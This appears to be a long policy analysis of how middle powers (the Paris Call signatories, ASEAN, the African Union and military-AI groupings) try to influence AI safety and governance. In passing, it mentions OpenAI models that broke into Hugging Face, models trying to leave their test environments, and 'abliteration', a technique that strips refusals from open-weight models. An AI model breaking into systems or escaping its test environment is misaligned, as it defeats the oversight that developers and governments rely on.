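On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. None of the six countries has a frontier developer, though France and Canada come close. Their governments cannot stop a company elsewhere from training a dangerous model, so their influence depends on what they can offer, withhold or check.

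### Four strategies for countries without a frontier developer

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) describes four ways a middle power can gain more control over the AI it uses.

| Strategy | Example | What the country gains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, with ASML | Other countries need its product | Large investment in something that may lose its importance |
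| Align with a superpower | The United Arab Emirates (UAE), with the United States | Advanced models and data centres, quickly | Dependence on one patron and exclusion from its rival's technology |
| Share sovereignty | The European Union (EU) | Pooled money, common rules and more bargaining power | Slow agreement, and discipline that members may resent |
| Hedge | Japan | The ability to change suppliers | Expensive integration, and suspicion from every side |

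Specialising gives a country the most leverage but is the hardest strategy to adopt from scratch. TSMC has been making chips since 1987, and nobody knows which companies will matter as much in the 2030s. A country can also lose a speciality when a foreign company buys it. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million. The deal looked at the time like a vote of confidence in British AI, but Chatham House now counts it as a major strategic loss and recommends that governments be able to block such purchases.

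A country that aligns with a patron relies on that patron staying willing to provide access. The UAE aligned with the United States from a strong position, as the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project. A poorer country would have less to offer and might have to accept the patron's standards as well as its chips.

Japan combines Nvidia chips and American cloud services with domestic companies such as SoftBank, and pays for Japanese-language models for government use. This protects it if one supplier fails, but much less against a decision in Washington, because the most important suppliers are all American. To hedge between the superpowers, Japan would also have to use Chinese models or hardware, and it could then lose some of the trust on which its American supplies depend.

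Most countries mix these approaches. The Netherlands specialises through ASML, shares sovereignty through the EU and has moved closer to the United States through Pax Silica. But all four strategies are mainly ways to obtain AI on better terms. A country could succeed at any of them and still have no say over whether a developer in California or Hangzhou trains a model that nobody can control.

### Pressing both superpowers to stop

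In a companion paper to their race model, Amadori and his co-authors propose that middle powers form a coalition to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. Members would accept restrictions on their own AI research and inspections to verify compliance. They would also put economic pressure on countries that refused to do the same, and this pressure would grow as more countries joined.

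The design addresses the free-rider problem in the model of coalition stability, because it would penalize countries that stayed outside. It is weakest at the start, when the first few members would have to restrict trade with the world's two largest economies but the coalition would be too small to do either much harm. The EU controls its members' trade policy, so Finland or France could not impose tariffs on its own and would need the EU's agreement to participate. The coalition would also have to grow quickly, because its threat to withhold supplies would no longer work once the superpowers had replaced their foreign chip suppliers.

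Middle powers could instead build advanced models together. Supporters often cite Airbus, which European countries created to compete with American aircraft makers. An aircraft design can sell for decades, but a frontier model falls behind within months, so a joint project would need continued funding for successive models. It would probably also still buy its chips from Nvidia. The partners would have to agree on who hosts the computers, who may copy the finished model and who decides whether it is too dangerous to release.

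So far governments have preferred national companies. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a $1.6 billion federal investment in Cohere shortly before the Paris meeting. A joint model would compete with Cohere and with France's Mistral, so it seems unlikely that either government would welcome it. A successful joint project could also add a competitor to the race that Amadori and his co-authors want to stop.

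Forethought's less ambitious proposal is that middle powers use the leverage they have now to bargain for guaranteed access to advanced AI later. The United States currently needs foreign chip equipment, energy, capital and political support against China. If AI eventually makes some of these less valuable, US partners will have less leverage.

Partners would struggle to make guaranteed access last longer than the leverage they used to get it. A contract with a developer doesn't bind that developer's government, as Anthropic's foreign users found in June 2026. A treaty would be stronger. A copy of the model on machines that the partner controls would be stronger still, but the United States would worry about theft of the weights. Guaranteed access would also do little for safety unless the partners bargained for test results and incident reports too.

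### Third countries as certifiers and mediators

The United States and China might each accept a limit on AI if they could be sure the other was keeping to it, but each fears that the other's inspectors would steal its secrets. According to the swing-state argument, countries that both powers want on their side, and that have not fully sided with either, could do the inspections instead. They would examine data centres and training records, then report only whether a superpower had kept its promise. They could also carry messages in a crisis and host negotiations.

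Nuclear arms control offers some support for the idea. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on ways for a country without nuclear weapons to verify that another country had dismantled a warhead. They built an "information barrier", a device that checks a sealed container for agreed features and displays only a yes or no. An equivalent for AI might confirm how much computing power a training run had used without revealing the model's weights or the training methods. It would be harder to design because software is easier to copy, alter and hide than a warhead.

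An older case is less encouraging. In 1985 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union was receptive, but the United States wanted to keep testing and did not accept. Trusted inspectors can help rivals who want a deal but doubt each other's honesty, though they can do little if a government does not want to be bound.

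A certifier needs technical skill and the trust of both sides, and few countries have both. The institutes with the most experience testing advanced models are in the United States and allied countries such as Britain and Japan. Singapore may be the best-placed exception. It led two strands of the institutes' joint testing and works with both China and the United States, although it is a founding member of Pax Silica. Kenya is the only country that belongs to both the institutes' network and WAICO, but it would probably need much more money and computing power before either superpower relied on its findings.

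The role is also risky, because a country that certified a breach would be accusing a superpower it may depend on for chips, trade or security. It would be safer for several countries to take on the role as a group, so that no single country had to make the accusation.

### Whether middle-power rules can steer frontier AI

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht rejects the idea that middle powers can steer frontier AI through regulation. The developers and the governments with the most power over them are elsewhere. If a middle power makes strict rules, companies may release their products there late or not at all, and Washington may treat the rules as an attack on American business. On this view, a government would do better to secure a useful place in the AI economy than to use its limited influence on rules that others can ignore.

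Meta's refusal to license some of its models in the EU supports his view, as does the American promise to resist foreign laws that apply to American companies. But others expect a Brussels effect. At a New York conference in September 2026, described in El Cronista's *UN*, Nick Moës of the non-profit Future Society said that European and Californian rules were already forcing companies to adapt their models worldwide. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, argued that the cost of training will lead companies to follow the strictest standard everywhere.

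McNerney's argument holds for some rules but not others. A developer can add a filter for users in one country with little work after training, and it can withhold a product from a market without retraining anything. But it cannot protect a model's weights from theft for Europeans alone, and the results of testing whether a model helps with biological weapons apply everywhere. Middle-power rules therefore have the best chance of steering frontier AI when they concern the model itself and the market is too valuable for developers to leave. Few middle powers other than the EU can meet the second condition. California's rules are poor evidence against Leicht, because many of the leading developers have their headquarters there.

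Another reply concedes much of his point. Governments that cannot decide how developers train their models may still be able to require them to report incidents. Speakers at the New York conference said that independent researchers, not the technology companies, had discovered both the break-in at Hugging Face and breaches in Australia's public healthcare system. A reporting duty costs companies less than a limit on training, so they have less reason to leave a market over it.

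### Who signed in Paris

About 50 people joined Macron's meeting, in person or by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. ABC Color reports that they included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain, along with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also took part.

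Most accounts list six signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. That is the count in Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the same six, citing the Canadian prime minister's office.

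Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, names nine signatories rather than six, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Global News also counts Japan as an endorser. The nine are France and every country whose leader the French presidency listed as attending, so the Dutch list may confuse attendance with signature. After the meeting, Finland's president confirmed his support for the declaration, while the British and Japanese leaders spoke about cooperation more generally, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The count of six is therefore more likely to be right, but the official lists still conflict.

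The ten companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia, though the Dutch list omits Sakana. Google, Meta and all Chinese companies are absent. Four non-profits also joined, including LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded. The Call remains open, but as of early December no other government or company appears to have announced that it had signed.

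The companies that signed the Call have stronger ties to governments that didn't sign than to those that did. Most of the computing power they use is American. Black Forest Labs is German, Domyn Italian, Sakana Japanese and Synthesia British, and none of those four governments is among the six that signed. Cohere and Mistral are the clearest cases of companies that signed alongside their own governments.

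Britain's absence is awkward because the Call relies on the international network of AI safety institutes, which Britain coordinates. Only two of the network's ten members, Canada and France, are among the six. Prime Minister Andy Burnham did offer the expertise of Britain's institute, and he plans to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also supported closer technical exchange but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Six days later Britain and Japan signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology, which none of the six had signed. They may have found the declaration easier to accept because its demands on AI developers are lighter.

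No public explanation for the American refusal has emerged. Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to regulate AI, so an American signature would have been surprising. Bessent's presence at least kept communication open, and his department already leads the American system for early access to frontier models.

The EU is on neither the list of signatories nor the published list of participants, although about 50 people attended the meeting and an unlisted EU official may have been among them. The Call refers to standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", but for general-purpose models in the EU the competent authority is the European Commission. Finland, France and the Netherlands have therefore promised a kind of oversight that they mostly cannot carry out themselves.

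The six are also unlikely to serve as neutral certifiers. Five belong to NATO, and Bahrain hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. China would have little reason to let any of them inspect its data centres.

### What the signatories promised

| Subject | Promise | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing frontier models, and a public repository for findings that are not sensitive | No deadline; developers support independent tests "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
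| Shutdown | Mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down models, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within the developer's control; no agreed trigger |
| Incident warnings | Early warning and information sharing on serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents | No fixed reporting time; signatories will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Liability | Governments recognise that laws must make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders | No promise to pass such a law |
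| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure, confidential channels for concerns about systemic risks | Only for concerns raised on reasonable grounds |

The promise on shutdown is the most useful addition to earlier texts because it covers models that a company has not released. A safeguard limited to released models would not have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Both companies have now signed the Call.

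A shutdown mechanism is only useful if it is used in time. Each developer still decides when to use it and has commercial reasons to wait for more evidence. The mechanism also cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Call addresses that problem in one sentence, in which developers acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

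Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already gives outsiders little access could claim to comply without changing anything. The signatories also accepted a stricter general principle that developers should follow national authorities' safety standards, with independent evaluation. This principle has force only where such standards exist, for now mainly in the EU.

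The public repository could bring more practical benefit. Each company reports its tests in its own way, so outsiders struggle to compare the results. With a standard format, a government in a country without a testing laboratory could see which models had passed which tests and which developers had published nothing. The text does not specify what the repository will hold, who will pay for it or when it will open.

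Incident reporting has the weakest wording of the three main subjects, although the summer's events had shown why it was needed. Signatories "recognize the value of strengthening" existing arrangements. They also intend to agree on how to classify incidents. This matters because if one company reports every attempt by a model to leave its test environment and another reports only successful ones, the more candid company will look more dangerous.

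### The charge that the Call lacks teeth

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, criticised the Call for having no means of enforcement. The signatories set no common limits on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA had argued in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors. Such a body could set common red lines for AI and verify that countries respected them. CeSIA expects voluntary principles to be abandoned, evaded or ignored.

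Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a similar complaint to Global News. He did not object to anything in the statement, but said it would fail unless regulators followed it up, because voluntary standards had failed before. Canada illustrates his concern because its government is now an investor in Cohere, which gives it a financial interest in a company whose safety it has promised to oversee.

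The criticism is sound, and on one point the Call is weaker than the commitments companies made in Seoul two years earlier, in 2024. They promised then to hold back a model they could not make safe enough, but the Call commits them only to being able to stop one. However, the Call mentions the Seoul commitments as groundwork, and companies that accepted them have not withdrawn them by signing the new text.

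Defenders of the Call could answer that common limits have to come after common measurements. Governments cannot agree that a model is too dangerous if their laboratories measure danger differently, and the evaluation framework is meant to fix that. This answer would be more convincing if it came with a deadline, since the common thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul never appeared. At the September conference in New York, experts had asked for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms. The signatories in Paris accepted shutdown mechanisms but not inspections, although outsiders would need inspections to check that the mechanisms work.

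### Whether the members would use their leverage together

The strongest asset among the six is ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, but it would be poorly suited to enforcing AI safety. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers such as TSMC, not to AI developers, so an embargo would hurt Taiwan first and reduce the supply of chips for everyone, including Europeans. ASML also depends on American technology, notably light sources from its San Diego subsidiary, which gives Washington a way to retaliate. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, so all it could still withhold from China is the sale and maintenance of older ones.

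The costs would also fall unevenly. Suppose that a threat to withhold machines made AI safer by an amount worth 1 to each of the six countries, but cost the Netherlands 4 in lost sales and retaliation. The group would gain 2 overall, but the Netherlands would lose 3 and would refuse unless the other five together paid it at least that much. Using the leverage together would therefore require a fund or some other way to compensate the Netherlands, and the Call contains none.

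Norway could use its sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including a stake in Microsoft, to vote for stricter safety reporting at shareholder meetings. However, a small minority stake cannot force a company to act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have so far been private. France can bring the subject to the UN Security Council, as it did in September, but the United States and China can each veto any binding decision.

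Recent behaviour gives little reason to expect a joint threat. France and the Netherlands opposed the American bill on ASML in December to protect the company's sales, and they did not offer to give up those sales in exchange for safety commitments.

Public procurement would be an easier place to start. The six governments could agree to buy advanced AI only from developers that publish independent evaluations in the Call's common format. No member would have to sacrifice a leading industry, and Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere all want government customers. The pressure would be mild because government contracts are small compared with the companies' other revenue, but companies could lose sales if they ignored the promises they made in Paris.

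## ASEAN and the African Union

Unlike the governments behind the Paris Call, which had to form a new group, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the African Union (AU) already had secretariats, summits and decades of shared diplomacy when they took up AI. ASEAN has eleven members and the AU has 55. Neither region has a frontier developer, and neither organisation can pass AI laws for its members as the EU can.

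### ASEAN's voluntary guide and binding trade agreement

ASEAN adopted its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. Secretary-General Kao (2025) called it a "baseline standard" for the region in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*. Digital ministers approved an expanded version and a roadmap for responsible AI in January 2025. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a University of Cambridge study, quotes the guide's advice that companies "should have safeguards" against automated decisions that worsen discrimination. The guide is voluntary, so companies do not have to follow this advice unless national law requires the same.

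In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders added an AI Safety Network, which is also voluntary. Its tasks include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and helping members develop safeguards. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that the leaders left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it. The secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Singapore is the only ASEAN member in the international network of safety institutes, so the other ten have the most to gain from a regional body, if it gets enough money to hire engineers.

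The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is a stronger commitment. Members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026 after three years of work. The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026) describes it as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cyber security and AI. It takes effect 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027, if governments ratify it in time.

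DEFA's AI rules are probably among its less binding parts, because ASEAN's 2023 plan for the negotiations put AI under "cooperation on emerging topics". Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, expects the first projects to deal with digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents.

ASEAN decides by consensus, so a single government can block a common position. In 2012 its foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement for the first time, because Cambodia, the chair, would not accept wording on the Philippines' and Vietnam's disputes with China in the South China Sea. A voluntary guide avoids such deadlocks because a government can ignore the passages it dislikes. DEFA avoids them by letting countries that are ready start a project while others join later. Gan said this would keep the slowest member from delaying the others. For years, though, companies may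 get some of the agreement's benefits in only a few countries.

The day after signing DEFA, ASEAN's leaders returned to voluntary commitments with a declaration on AI for small businesses. It encourages members to strengthen voluntary frameworks in line with their own laws, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*. Banks may move faster than governments. Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026) reports that the region's banking associations agreed in the same week to work towards a common AI baseline, because different national rules could make it hard to use the same system across borders. A baseline that banks need for their business could have more practical effect than the guide.

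### Hedging in Southeast Asia

No ASEAN member is known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Singapore and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica. Seven others have signed the WAICO agreement: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. Thailand and Timor-Leste are on neither list.

These lists make the region look more divided than it is, because they leave out bilateral deals. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia followed in February 2026 (Simanjuntak, Asia Society Policy Institute, 2026). All three agreements cover critical minerals, and the three countries also joined WAICO in July. They obtained American trade terms without the public alignment with Washington that they associate with Pax Silica.

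| Country | Ties to the United States | Ties to Chinese-led groupings | Main assets in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Founder of Pax Silica | Outside WAICO | About 10% of world chip production; an AI safety institute |
| Philippines | Pax Silica member since April 2026 | Outside WAICO | Minerals, electronics factories and a site for an industrial hub |
| Indonesia | Trade agreement of February 2026 | Founder of WAICO | Minerals and ASEAN's largest population |
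| Vietnam | Outside Pax Silica | WAICO signatory since late July 2026 | Chip assembly and testing |

Singapore and the Philippines signed the same declaration for different reasons. In a 2026 survey by the Singaporean research institute ISEAS, 76.8% of Philippine respondents said they would choose the United States over China if they had to pick one. In Singapore, 66.3% would choose China, up from 47.1% a year earlier. The survey mostly covers professionals such as officials, academics and business people, so it is better evidence of elite opinion than of public opinion. Simanjuntak thinks signing was an easy political gain for the Philippines, while Singapore was balancing its trade with China against its security ties with the United States.

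Singapore also had commercial reasons for joining. Ang (2025), in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, cites a local academic who expects membership to give the country a say in joint chip ventures and some protection against supply shocks. Membership did not protect Singapore from the American licence requirement of November 2026.

The Philippines has more at stake in territory and security. Officials told a Senate hearing in August that the planned hub at New Clark City would attract about $70 billion over ten years, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. The article argues that the hub would give the United States and its allies another reason to protect shipping in the South China Sea. But Filipinos protested against the project in June, and the organisers warned that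 foreign corporations would control the country's minerals.

Indonesia would find it harder to join an American supply group. It mines more than half of the world's nickel, and Chinese companies own much of its refining industry.

Vietnam's membership of a Chinese-led group has evidently not required it to give up American factories or European ideas about regulation. Its AI law took effect in March 2026 and, like the EU's, imposes stricter duties on higher-risk systems. Its chip industry depends heavily on foreign companies such as Intel, which has a large assembly and testing plant in Ho Chi Minh City. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, reports that Vietnam aims to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years.

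ASEAN hedges as an organisation too. In 2024 it agreed with the United States to collaborate on compatible approaches to AI governance, but only "noted" China's Global AI Governance Initiative. It also agreed to work with India on skills and infrastructure. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) uses the term "technological swing states" for middle powers with the technological capacity and strategic flexibility to mediate between Washington and Beijing. Singapore fits this description best. Most other ASEAN members have the flexibility but much less capacity.

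### The African Union's strategy and its missing money

The AU adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Like ASEAN's guide, the strategy is not binding. It runs from 2025 to 2030, starting with institutions, national strategies and fundraising, then moving on to larger projects. It aims to use AI for development in areas such as farming, health and education, and to give Africa a greater role in writing global rules.

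It also has no dedicated budget. Governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be financed from public, private and charitable sources. The AU cannot provide anything close to that, since its annual budget is well below $1 billion and foreign donors pay for most of its programmes. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), records African calls for regional computing centres, training and ways to fund them.

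By most counts in 2025, around 15 African Union members had a national AI strategy, less than a third of the membership, though only some counts included drafts. The total has probably grown since. Mauritius published a strategy in 2018, Egypt in 2021, Rwanda in 2023 and Kenya in 2025.

Computing capacity is even more concentrated. South Africa has the continent's largest data-centre industry, and Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria have much of the rest. In 2025 the African company Cassava Technologies announced that it would install 3,000 advanced Nvidia chips in South Africa and another 12,000 in the other four countries over several years. The total of 15,000 would be 15% of the number planned for a single European gigafactory.

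Thirteen AU members, less than a quarter of the total, have signed the WAICO agreement. Among the five AU members with the most computing capacity, Kenya and South Africa have signed, while Egypt, Morocco and Nigeria have not. No confirmed member of Pax Silica is African, so most African governments have so far had to choose between joining WAICO and joining neither group.

A binding African agreement on AI would probably take many years. The AU's convention on cyber security and personal data, adopted in 2014, needed only 15 ratifications to take effect but did not reach that number until 2023.

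### The Cambridge study of "pragmatic pluralism"

Turobov and colleagues are more optimistic about these institutions. They argue that regional bodies are building a practical alternative, which they call "pragmatic pluralism", to American, Chinese and European models of AI governance. Their central idea is functional equivalence, meaning that different rules can produce the same result.

The researchers collected 327 official documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024 from ASEAN, the AU, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). A language model helped with the first round of coding by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand, and mapped which forums shared them. They counted a theme as present in a forum if that forum's documents mentioned it at least eight times. Ten themes met this threshold in all four forums, including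 education, work, climate policy and gender equality.

To judge equivalence, they selected quotations about a common problem and compared the approach in each.

| Forum | Documents | Approach to bias | Approach to transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEC | 72 | Supervised trials of new systems and policies | Careful human judgement about when to use AI |
| ASEAN | 85 | Safeguards by those who deploy AI | Telling people when AI is involved in a decision |
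| AU | 99 | Work to close social and regional gaps | AI that fits African culture and aspirations |
| G20 | 71 | Training data from many languages and cultures | Shared, non-binding principles |

The study concludes from its comparison on bias that the tools differ "but the safety outcome is the same". This conclusion is unsupported because the study does not measure any outcomes, such as whether lenders in Jakarta and Nairobi discriminate less after their governments adopt these different approaches. The quotations show only that all four forums want to reduce bias. The study also overstates some commitments, for example by saying that ASEAN "mandates" safeguards that the guide only recommends.

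Turobov, the study's lead author, made a similar claim about transparency in July 2026, seven months after the study appeared. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) states that all four approaches let people examine, contest and correct AI decisions. But someone refused a bank loan cannot contest the decision just by learning that AI played a part in it. They also need to know the reasons and have access to someone with the power to change the result.

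Even the agreement on aims is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institutions involved have overlapping memberships. Turobov presents these institutions as having reached similar priorities independently, but seven ASEAN countries belong to APEC, Indonesia belongs to ASEAN, APEC and the G20, and the AU joined the G20 in 2023. Some of the ASEAN texts are joint statements with the United States or India. Officials who attend several of these forums may reuse the same language.

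The study found that APEC and the G20 favour letting data cross borders, while the AU and ASEAN put more weight on local control. However, ASEAN now has a binding agreement, DEFA, meant partly to make such transfers easier.

Turobov and colleagues answer the objection that these frameworks lack enforcement by arguing that training officials is itself a way to secure compliance. A government without qualified staff cannot carry out complex safety checks, however severe the penalty. This is a good reason to fund training, but the study includes no compliance figures showing that training works better than penalties.

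It is also persuasive about which people existing rules leave out. Very small businesses employ about 117 million people in ASEAN countries, more than formal companies do. A law that relies on an employer's legal department will not protect a street trader whose payment app uses AI to decide whether she can borrow. Regulators would have to set duties for the app's provider instead.

### Whether members would bargain better together

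Daily Tribune's *Philippines Advances Digital Trade and Energy Cooperation Under ASEAN Chairship* (2026) reports that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines said at the November summit that ASEAN should not be "just customers to the AI revolution". Simanjuntak suggests that if ASEAN members negotiated with Washington together, they could demand investment in local mineral processing, technology transfers, and a warning before the United States restricts access to frontier models. DEFA could help by giving them common standards to negotiate from.

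She thinks a joint position is unlikely. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia had made their own deals before anyone signed DEFA. Critical minerals are concentrated in Indonesia and the Philippines, so those two countries would add the most to a joint position but also have the most to gain from negotiating alone.

Requiring consensus makes it riskier to wait for a joint deal. Suppose Indonesia can get a deal worth 3 on its own now, or one worth 5 if all eleven members agree. If each member independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is about 57%. If Indonesia gets nothing when the joint deal fails, waiting is worth only 2.8 on average, so Indonesia does better by signing alone. With three members, the chance of agreement rises to about 86%, and even a joint deal worth 4 would be better than a separate one.

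Liu recommends small coalitions of this kind, built around each member's strengths. Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam work on different stages of chip production and might bargain together over investment and export licences, but they would have to trust one another despite the divide between Pax Silica and WAICO. ASEAN as a whole could more easily start by asking for advance notice of restrictions on models, because no member would have to give up a mine or a factory.

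The AU's greatest collective strength is political. Its members hold 54 of the 193 seats in the UN General Assembly, enough to influence what the UN does about AI. They find it harder to coordinate economic bargaining. For example, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, signed its own minerals partnership with the United States in December 2025.

Shared computing centres would suit the many African countries that cannot afford their own. But governments would have to agree on a host, and many would have to send data abroad. The AU's 2022 data framework describes data sovereignty as each state's control over data that its networks generate or carry. That principle would make it difficult for Togo, for example, to rely on a computing centre in South Africa.

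## Groupings on military AI

African governments have used their numbers at the UN to press for limits on autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that Algeria called for binding rules on behalf of these governments in September 2026. Autonomous weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without human input. Some air-defence systems have worked this way against incoming missiles for decades, but advances in AI make it easier to build weapons that seek out vehicles or people.

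Countries group differently on AI weapons than on chips or models. In 2025 and 2026, the United States voted with Russia against UN resolutions on these weapons, while most American allies did not. The EU's AI Act and the civilian AI summits leave out military uses, so governments have dealt with those in separate texts and talks.

### The American Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at The Hague in February 2023. By November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The total reached 58 by the end of 2024. The endorsers include Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, according to the South China Morning Post. Libya and the Dominican Republic also joined, according to CNAS's *The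 Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), so a state does not need an advanced military AI programme to take part.

The text, which appears in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, requires military AI to comply with international law and to operate within a responsible human chain of command. Its ten measures ask governments, among other things, to:

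- review whether their military AI can be used lawfully
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, including weapons
- train operators to understand a system's limits and not to trust its output blindly
- test systems throughout their service life
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

The Declaration does not ban any weapon or reserve any particular decision for a human. The February 2023 version asked states to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that clause before the November relaunch. The Declaration is not legally binding, and each government judges its own compliance. It also required little change from the United States, because American forces already had rules on most of the subjects it covers.

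The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the Declaration, but it has opposed or declined to endorse later texts with similar aims. Other governments can still follow the ten measures, but they have less reason to expect Washington to promote them or to object when an endorser ignores them.

Domestic US rules matter more for actual weapons. The main one is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

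The June 2026 US memorandum on AI in national security provided for a revision of this directive. The revision matters to other governments because the United States argues that national review makes a treaty unnecessary, and that argument depends on how demanding the review is. A treaty appeals to countries that might face these weapons partly because it is much harder to change than a directive, which a president can have rewritten without asking Congress or any ally.

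### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean research school, records how support for the summits' outcome documents changed.

| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
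| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by July 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

All three documents are voluntary. The IET reported that governments at The Hague committed to using military AI in line with their international legal obligations. This commitment requires little of a state that believes it already does so, which may explain why the United States and China both accepted the text.

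Support fell at A Coruña, but by less than it first appeared. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that about a third of the countries at the summit endorsed the declaration on the day. Three weeks later, RSIS counted 40 endorsers among the 85 countries that attended. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45, which is still at least 15 fewer than in Seoul.

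Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate to sign. The Spanish list partly fits that account. It includes 24 of NATO's 32 members; the missing members are the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia. Poland and the Baltic states border Russian territory and depend heavily on American protection, so they have good reason to avoid a text that the United States has refused. They may also want to avoid limiting their choice of weapons, since all four have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Finland has also left that treaty and has a much longer border with Russia, yet it endorsed the A Coruña document.

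RSIS finds that the document includes only two of the five core recommendations made by an international commission set up through the summits: to base military AI on law and ethics, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible. Governments left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS attributes the first omission to nuclear-armed states, which do not want conditions on their arsenals, and the other two to the cost of new institutions.

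The Netherlands and South Korea have had more success at the UN, where they sponsored resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 resolution won 167 votes, nearly four times the number of endorsements for the A Coruña document. But it mainly set up three days of informal talks in Geneva, which governments can support without changing how their armed forces use AI.

### A new treaty or existing law

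Governments disagree most sharply about whether autonomous weapons need their own treaty. Supporters generally want a "two-tier" treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and those that target people directly.

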